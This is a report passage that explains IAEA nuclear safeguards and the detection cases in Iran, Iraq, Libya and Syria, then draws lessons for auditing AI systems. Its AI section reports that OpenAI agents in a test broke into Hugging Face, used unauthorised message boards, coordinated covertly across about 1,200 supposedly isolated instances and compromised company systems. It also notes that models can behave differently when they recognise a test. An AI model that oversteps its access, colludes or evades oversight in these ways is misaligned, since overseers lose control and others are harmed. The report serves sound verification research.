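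The *state-level concept* replaces this with a plan for the whole country. The agency introduced the first such plan in 2001 and began using the name in its report for 2004. A plan starts with *acquisition path analysis*, in which the evaluation group lists every technically plausible route the state could take to obtain material for a weapon and divides each into steps.

In one of the agency's examples, a state has a declared plant for processing uranium and a declared research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor, and separate the plutonium in a secret laboratory. Inspectors already visit the plant and the reactor, so they can look there for signs that the state took uranium or irradiated targets, but they would have to find the workshop and the laboratory. Iraq used a similar route to make its 5 g of plutonium.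 The analysis ends once the state has the material, so it does not cover weapon design.

The group then estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes three categories of up to two years, two to five years, and more than five years. To make the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times. Short routes and routes that involve enrichment, reprocessing or weapons-usable material get higher detection goals. The group sets a target for each step and chooses checks to meet it.

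A state must complete every step of a route, but inspectors need to detect only one. If they have a 60% chance of noticing that used fuel is missing and, independently, a 50% chance of finding the secret plant that received it, their chance of missing both is only 20% (0.4 × 0.5).

### Dividing 30 inspection days

Suppose a country has a reactor and a uranium mine, and the IAEA can spend 30 inspection days there each year. The government could get weapon material in two ways:

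- It could take used fuel from the reactor and separate the plutonium in a secret plant, which would take one year.
- It could enrich uranium from the mine in a secret centrifuge plant, which would take four years.

Suppose also that each day of checks at the reactor has a 10% chance of exposing the plutonium route, and each day of visits to workshops and laboratories has a 5% chance of exposing the enrichment route. The agency wants at least an 80% chance each year of detecting the shorter route and at least a 50% chance of detecting the longer one.

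After n days, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9^n for plutonium and 1 − 0.95^n for enrichment. The agency needs 16 days to reach the plutonium goal and 14 to reach the enrichment goal, which uses all 30 days.

| Use of the 30 days | Plutonium, one year | Enrichment, one year | Enrichment, four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the reactor | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 at the reactor, 14 elsewhere | 81% | 51% | 94% |

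If inspectors spend every day at the reactor, their chance of detecting the plutonium route rises by 15 percentage points, but they have no chance of detecting enrichment. The 50% goal for enrichment is stricter than it looks, because the government would have to avoid detection four years in a row.

The 5% figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because inspectors cannot reliably measure their chance of finding a secret plant. If they visit the wrong workshops every year, they are no more likely to find it in four years than in one. In 2014 the IAEA planned to keep using detection probabilities for declared facilities, but to describe its efforts to detect undeclared work only in more general terms. The agency can also save time by checking a step that several routes share, or by pursuing several objectives on one visit.

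### What the agency concludes about each state

For 1986, the IAEA published a single conclusion, which covered the material under its safeguards but not anything that states had hidden. Since 2003, it has drawn different conclusions for different states in its annual statement, depending on the type of agreement each state has and how far the evaluation has progressed.

| Agreements in force | Conclusion if the IAEA finds no sign of a violation |
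|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement for specified items | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
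| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

The IAEA first drew the *broader conclusion* about a state in 1999. Its report *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains that the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities without the wider access and information that the Additional Protocol provides. Even with the protocol, the broader conclusion means only that the agency looked widely, settled the questions that arose and found nothing wrong.

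The IAEA reconsiders the broader conclusion every year. For 2024 it drew that conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 other states with a protocol, it limited its conclusion to declared material. Ukraine has lost the broader conclusion because the agency cannot verify some of the country's declared material during the war. The European Union says this is outside Ukraine's control, and the agency found no sign of a violation there.

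The IAEA draws no conclusion for some states. In June 2025, 13 states still had an old version of the *small quantities protocol*, a supplement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old version suspends their duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency has almost nothing to judge. For 2025, the agency also drew no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the stock of highly enriched uranium, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

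The graded statement is much more informative than the one for 1986, but its categories are still coarse. The same wording can cover a state that has left awkward questions unanswered for years, a state whose protocol took effect recently, and a state that has refused the protocol altogether.

The broader conclusion also benefits states, because the agency can then inspect their declared facilities less often. By 2014 it had such arrangements, called *integrated safeguards*, with 53 states. This frees inspectors for other work, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency will reduce its checks in a country that needs more.

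### The dispute of 2012–14

In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, asked the agency to explain the state-level concept. The agency's report of August 2013 presented it as a continuation of work begun after Iraq. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, calls some governments' response "decidedly vitriolic" in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She writes that some of them used the occasion to question measures that had been in place since the early 1990s.

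Critics feared that the agency's judgements would become subjective or political. When every reactor of one type gets the same checks, a government can easily see whether the agency is treating it fairly. If the number of visits depends on an analyst's assessment of the whole country, a government with powerful enemies may expect more visits, especially when those enemies supply the agency with intelligence.

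The agency's staff answered that uniform checks waste effort, because inspectors repeat activities that add little in a particular country. They said such checks also miss hidden work if inspectors concentrate on what a state has declared, as happened in Iraq. In their view, fairness means applying the same method to every state, even if some states then get more visits than others.

To limit bias, the staff named six factors that they would consider and promised to use no others:

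- the state's agreements and the agency's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- whether techniques such as remote monitoring are practical there
- how well the state and the agency cooperate
- the agency's experience of working in the country.

Cooperation seems the easiest of these to judge on political grounds. The agency defined it mostly by things it can record, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get visas, but someone still has to decide whether a state has answered a question adequately. The staff also said that path analysis would consider only what a state could do, without guessing what it intended.

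The Board took note of the 2013 report but wanted more detail. The agency invited written comments from all member states, held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, and issued its longer explanation that August. In it, the agency promised that the concept would give it no new rights and would not be used to obtain the Additional Protocol's access from states that had refused the protocol. It also said that material accounting would remain central and that, in states without the broader conclusion, checks based on the old criteria would remain the main method at declared facilities. The General Conference welcomed the clarifications, and later resolutions have repeated this.

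The settlement saved the concept by restricting it most where governments were most likely to object. The agency could adapt its inspections most freely in the states it already had most reason to trust. That made it easier to reduce effort in those states than to focus more effort on states it had doubts about.

### The method since 2014

The agency finished updating the 53 existing plans in 2016, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. In 2019 the agency began a project to make the plans more consistent, and it completed the new procedure in 2024. The standard times, detection goals and targets for each step come from this project. The critics' concern about subjective judgement was at least partly reasonable, since the agency spent about five years reducing the scope for such judgement.

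By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the refined method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected yearly number of visits and other field activities stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. This is some evidence against the fear that tailored plans would lead to many more inspections for disfavoured countries. But all 45 states already had the broader conclusion, so few of them were likely targets for extra inspections. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion.

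Outsiders cannot easily check whether the agency treats states consistently, because each plan is an internal document. The agency consults the state concerned, particularly about inspections on its territory, but a government cannot compare its plan with another state's. The European Union supports the concept, but said in June 2026 that it looked forward to more information about how the agency was developing and using it.

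## Judging whether the nuclear reforms worked

Between 2002 and 2008, the IAEA learned that four more states had hidden nuclear work from its inspectors. All four had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Only South Korea had an Additional Protocol in force when its hidden work was revealed, and that protocol had taken effect six months earlier.

| State | Time undetected | Who brought it to light | Agreement in force | What inspectors added |
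|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 20 years | Intelligence agencies, 2002 | Comprehensive agreement only | Confirmed the enrichment plant and found further equipment and sites |
| Libya | About 20 years | Libya, after talks with Britain and the United States, 2003 | Comprehensive agreement only | Checked what Libya disclosed |
| South Korea | About 4 years for the latest experiment, over 20 for the earliest | South Korea, 2004 | Comprehensive agreement, with a protocol for the last six months | Checked the amounts and dates |
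| Syria | About 6 years | Israel and the United States, 2007–08 | Comprehensive agreement only | Found uranium traces and judged that the building was very likely a reactor |

### How the four cases came out

In February 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's safeguards agreement had been in force for 29 years without a recorded infraction. Hibbs (2015), in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*, credits the discovery to intelligence agencies, whose governments briefed the IAEA in 2002. Several governments had already passed on signs of undeclared work in the 1990s, and Iran let inspectors visit a few sites, but the inspectors could not confirm anything.

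Iran did not yet have to declare the half-built plant, because it had not yet accepted the stricter reporting deadlines of 1992. But it had broken its agreement, for instance by testing centrifuges with uranium gas and separating plutonium without telling the agency.

Iran at first refused to let inspectors take environmental samples at suspected undeclared sites. When it agreed, they found traces of enriched uranium at an important workshop, even though someone had altered the building. In December 2003 Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied voluntarily until February 2006. With the new access, inspectors found reprocessing equipment in early 2004, and that summer they visited six locations linked to work ranging from ore processing to lasers.

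Hibbs nevertheless concludes that the most important revelations of 2003 and 2004 came from Iran's own corrected declarations. Iran admitted to laser enrichment, work on a more advanced centrifuge and secret experiments in converting uranium. Inspectors were taking samples and governments were supplying data on Iran's purchases at the time, so it is hard to say how much Iran would have disclosed without that pressure.

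Libya began its secret nuclear work in the early 1980s and later bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped and searched. In December, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it was giving up the programme. The announcement did not result from anything inspectors had measured, and they visited Libya's undeclared facilities afterwards.

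South Korea's case was much less serious. In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, the government told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched about 0.2 g of uranium with lasers in 2000. The IAEA had inspected the country throughout. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, credits the protocol with helping to bring the experiments to light. This is some of the best evidence for the protocol, because a government that has to list its research and expects inspectors to follow up has a good reason to disclose past experiments. Baker also credits the protocol with helping to reveal past experiments in Egypt, but Egypt had not accepted a protocol, so that example does not support the claim.

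Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007. American officials later said that Syria had begun building a reactor there in 2001. The IAEA received the intelligence only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria left some of their questions unanswered and gave at least one answer that they could disprove. It said that a suspicious shipment of material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping papers, the material was for filtering acid. The IAEA did not request a special inspection, and it did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

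### What the pattern supports

Together with Iraq, these cases show that inspectors working under only a comprehensive agreement could not reliably detect secret plants. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built them while inspectors were checking their declared material. The IAEA caught North Korea's false account of its plutonium, but it did so using samples from a declared plant.

No comparable miss has come to light under the Additional Protocol. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while a protocol was in force. The nearest case is again Iran, which applied its protocol a second time from 2016 to February 2021. In that period, inspectors sampled three undeclared locations, at least some of which governments had told them about, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Baker could not tell how long the work had escaped notice,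 but the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that the locations had been part of a secret programme Iran ran until the early 2000s. The case is therefore mainly an old miss from before Iran accepted the protocol, and the protocol helped inspectors uncover it more than 15 years late.

This clean record may overstate how well the protocol works, because states choose whether to accept it, and a government planning a secret plant has a strong reason to refuse. Iran, Libya and Syria were all outside the protocol when they did their hidden work. The difference between the two groups of states may therefore reflect who accepts the protocol as much as what inspectors can find with it.

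The count also leaves out undetected programmes. If five governments had started secret programmes under the protocol and inspectors had found two, outsiders would know only about those two and would calculate a detection rate of 100%, when the true rate was 40%. Even a complete count would be unreliable with so few cases. If three governments had cheated, inspectors using methods that worked only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight.

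Baker gives two reasons to think that few large programmes remain secret. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons. And states often reveal what they did after their leaders or circumstances change, as South Africa, Libya and Yugoslavia did to varying degrees. These are good reasons to doubt that many finished arsenals are still unknown, but they apply less well to programmes that a government abandoned early or has not yet finished.

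In many states, the protocol has also been in force for less time than a secret nuclear program can last. Iran hid its work for about 20 years. Roughly 50 of the states that now have a protocol have accepted it since March 2009, so if one of them began cheating the day its protocol took effect, it would not yet have hidden its work for as long as Iran did.

A broader measure of success is that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT. Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued them as members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it acquired nuclear weapons. But inspectors can take only part of the credit. A war stopped Iraq, an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor, and Libya gave up its programme in negotiations.

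The work in Iran also exposed weaknesses in the protocol. By 2005, according to Hibbs, the agency's staff had concluded that the protocol set no deadline for answering their questions, gave them no right to interview people, and did not make states report nuclear equipment from domestic suppliers. These limits may never matter when a state cooperates fully, but they did in Iran. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers closed some of the gaps, but only for Iran. It added deadlines for settling disputes over access, and a channel through which Iran had to get approval for nuclear-related purchases.

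### Wider access or better tips

Baute argues that wider powers would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. This seems to conflict with Baker's finding that tips from intelligence agencies remain irreplaceable for detecting undeclared plants.

Baker's evidence comes from the four states where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council. None of these investigations began mainly because of the IAEA's routine processes. Baker also quotes several specialists who agree, and found none who disagreed.

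The count is a little unfair to the agency in North Korea, where its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration before anyone showed it photographs of the waste sites. It is also weak evidence of how well inspectors could do under the protocol, since almost none of the evidence comes from states that had one, as Baker acknowledges. One of the specialists was writing in 1992, five years before the protocol existed. Still, the explanation behind the count is convincing. The IAEA cannot recruit informants or intercept messages, as intelligence agencies can. Satellite images do not make up for this, because an analyst still has to know which of a country's many ordinary-looking buildings to study.

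The two claims are compatible because they concern different places. Tuwaitha was a declared site that inspectors already visited, so the right to enter any building there would have been enough to make secret work very risky. Natanz and the Syrian reactor were away from declared sites, and inspectors needed a reason to look there. Baute also lists information from other governments among the things the agency had lacked, and does not claim that access alone would have been enough.

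In Iran in the 1990s, both outside information and inspectors' access were weak. The tips were too vague to identify a plant, and inspectors visited by invitation, with no right to insist on seeing more. Hibbs names the missing protocol and the lack of solid outside information as two likely reasons the agency found nothing before 2002. With wider access, the inspectors could have followed up even a vague tip by visiting more places, but without any tip they might have reached Natanz only by luck.

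### When inspectors were right and governments were wrong

A verification system can also fail by finding a violation that does not exist. In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of this in 247 inspections at 147 sites. He also reported that Iraq seemed to have imported no uranium since 1990, that it no longer had a centrifuge programme, and that documents purporting to show a recent uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search afterwards, found no revived programme.

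Baute traces the governments' mistake largely to the four years before November 2002, when no inspectors were in Iraq. Without inspection results to correct them, analysts accepted worst-case readings of unclear intelligence and of attempted purchases. Defectors could exaggerate or invent stories that nobody could check. Satellite images helped the IAEA prepare for inspections but could not show whether nuclear work was going on inside a building. When inspectors returned, they dealt with most of the governments' concerns within three months.

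Baute ran that work, so he was likely to think well of it, but the Iraq Survey Group had no reason to flatter the IAEA, and its results strongly support his view.

But one correct report that inspectors found nothing is weak evidence that they searched well, because even inspectors who search poorly will be right when there is nothing to find. The IAEA also reported no violation in Iraq in the 1980s. The 2002–03 search deserves more confidence because it was much broader. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time and knew the old programme's sites, equipment and staff in detail from the 1990s. Even so, ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors needed more time to be sure about the years without inspections.

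This success does not show that the Additional Protocol works, because inspectors' powers in Iraq went far beyond it. It is better evidence about how to use intelligence. Within about a year, governments gave the IAEA a correct tip about Natanz and false claims about Iraq, and the agency could tell which was true only by sending inspectors to check. A rule against using intelligence would have delayed the discovery of Natanz, and a rule requiring inspectors to accept it would have made the agency endorse the false claims about Iraq.

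### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

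On 2 July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, but at first it did not shut inspectors out completely. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to an IAEA statement (2025). The next day the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which stopped inspections once more.

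Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June the IAEA's head said that an interim US–Iranian deal required access for inspectors, but Iran replied that important sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). As of 19 November 2026, Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

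Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let anyone verify that it exists. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its condition, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a bombed network of tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the reporting rules of 1992, Iran would have had to give the agency design information when it decided to build the plant, but it stopped applying those rules in February 2021. Iran is the only state with both significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that is not applying the rules.

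The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By November 2026, the agency had been unable to check the stock for 17 months, although its goal for such material is to detect a loss within one month.

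Iran's ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied, citing the agency, that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections. Iran has grounds to fear that revealing a plant's location could help someone bomb it, but that would not explain why inspectors cannot visit the research reactor in Tehran, which the 2025 strikes did not damage and whose location is well known. The IAEA's position is that the safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances.

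This failure differs from the one before 2002, when inspectors did not know that Natanz existed. Inspectors now know that the uranium exists, who had it last and roughly how much there was, and they report openly that they cannot verify it. Better samples, more open-source analysis and the Additional Protocol help inspectors work out where to look. They cannot help much against a government that knows what inspectors want to see and refuses to show it, because only other governments can pressure it to do so.

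When a state refuses access, inspectors can still end up missing a violation. In early 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what they were carrying. The agency has also had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, so it does not know how many Iran has. If Iran moved both uranium and centrifuges to a secret site, inspectors might again need a tip to find it. Even if they regained access, they would have to reconstruct what had happened while they were shut out, much as they did in South Africa.

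The Board has twice had to decide when to escalate. In 2003 it chose not to find Iran in breach, and it reported Iran to the Security Council only in February 2006. Hibbs thinks a prompt finding might have strengthened the agency's credibility, but the agency could have lost the cooperation through which it learned much of what it knows about the programme. After its finding of June 2025, the Board again waited more than a year. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, defends the delay as a chance for Iran to cooperate, but the agency gained much less from this delay than from the first.

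On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to cooperate and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral and jointly declared that it had no legal basis. Because either country can veto any action by the Council, the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

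## Finding out why AI audits and evaluations miss problems

Inspectors missed Iraq's programme partly because they lacked access and information, and partly because the IAEA did not use all its powers. AI audits and evaluations can fail for similar reasons. They can also fail in ways that nuclear inspections cannot, because an AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The table lists six causes, each with a case from 2025 or 2026.

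| Why the check misses something | Case |
|---|---|
| The developer decides what investigators may examine | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Outsiders have to accept the developer's own account | Anthropic's statement on how much AI speeds up its research, 2026 |
| Testers examine a different version from the one released | Meta's Llama 4, 2025 |
| Test material has leaked into training | SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, 2025–26 |
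| The test draws out too little of the model's ability | British tests with simulated cyberattacks, 2026 |
| The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | OpenAI's o3, 2025 |

### When the developer sets the scope

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI *agents*, models that work on their own with software tools, try to break into practice programs. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

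OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the terms allowed the investigators to answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents hid what they were doing. The terms did not allow them to study whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

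The dates excluded other activity that OpenAI itself reported. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI explained that a model had first gained administrator access to a shared software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those are sensible limits for a study of the attack, but they are too narrow for a study of how OpenAI's agents behave in general.

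The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 *transcripts*, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the rest of the board, which came to 1.2 million entries. But OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in it already knew about, so the collection could easily have left out agents that did something else.

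On a second visit, the investigators tested how complete the collection was by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. By that time the investigators had submitted two versions of their report, both with warnings about missing data.

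OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the enlarged collection. If the agents that wrote 5% of the messages had been missing from the collection, the chance of matching at least 99 would have been only about 4%. Many transcripts still had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

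Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls reading that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assuming the report was garbled.

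OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It let the investigators print 30 of the more than 100 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning in their private version. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

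Some commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, were much harsher. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. This made the answers far more reliable, but the seven questions stayed the same. The message test could reveal transcripts missing from the agreed dates, but not from the weeks before or after.

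METR also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 and found gaps, including training runs that nobody was monitoring.

### When outsiders have only the developer's account

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in one of its regular reports on the risks from its models that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers had no way to check this, and the number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at that level. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects its models improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

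METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

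METR also made its own estimate between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staff surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

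The range is so wide because the estimate depends on the method used to analyse the test scores. METR's main analysis gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts only for errors in the scores. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

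Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped suddenly once and then returned to its old pace. The scores of the unreleased internal models make that hard to believe. An outsider could therefore have analysed every published score correctly and still underestimated the acceleration.

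Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it told them that it had.

The public still cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Readers who previously had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR as well. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down the acceleration, but readers still cannot examine the redacted evidence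 themselves.

Other reviews have had much less evidence to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can still find weak arguments, as METR (2026) did in May when it judged the survey evidence in Anthropic's February report too weak to support the company's conclusion. But they would have difficulty noticing a false number or a missing experiment.

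### When testers examine a different version

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. It announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score placed it second. The version that people could download was different, and TechCrunch reported that month that it came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it.

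LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have been clearer about having tuned the model to please human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see how the model had won them. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all types of custom variants. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, separately denied a rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions.

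Meta's announcement was technically accurate, since it included the word "experimental" and the score was correct for the model tested, but the released model was a different one. Nuclear inspectors face a similar risk of weighing the right amount of material in the wrong container, which they prevent with seals and serial numbers. A digital fingerprint of the model's files can help confirm that the tested and released models are the same. The tester also has to record the instructions, filters and other software around the model, because these can change its behaviour too.

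Choosing which version's score to publish can mislead readers even without special tuning. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the study. If a company submits 27 equally good models, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for this without knowing how many models the company tested.

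### Scores that are too high or too low

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a published test's questions and answers. A model that has memorised an answer will score higher than its ability warrants. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real programming problems from public projects, and developers used it for years to show how well their models could write software.

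Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the description of a problem, but not the project's code, and asked which file needed fixing. On SWE-Bench problems, the best model named the correct file up to 76% of the time. On problems from projects outside SWE-Bench, the best result was 53%. The gap shows that the models had an advantage on the test that they would not have on unfamiliar software. It does not prove that they had memorised the solutions, because models can sometimes guess a file from the description, and well-known projects appear in training data for many reasons.

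OpenAI found more direct evidence and stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution, or specific details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Models therefore got credit for things they remembered and lost credit for correct work, and the final score doesn't show which error was larger.

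When testing for a dangerous ability, an auditor should worry more about a score that is too low than one that is too high. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks and limited the number of *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. When it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million, results improved by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. Even with accurate measurements, testers who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could do.

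The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task one time in twenty, a tester who tries once will probably report that it cannot do the task. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of seeing at least one success. A criminal who can check whether an attack worked can keep trying until one does.

A test can show that a model has an ability, but if the model fails, the test shows only that these testers did not bring the ability out. Nuclear inspectors don't face quite the same problem, because 8 kg of plutonium weighs the same however they handle it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

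### When a model recognises a test

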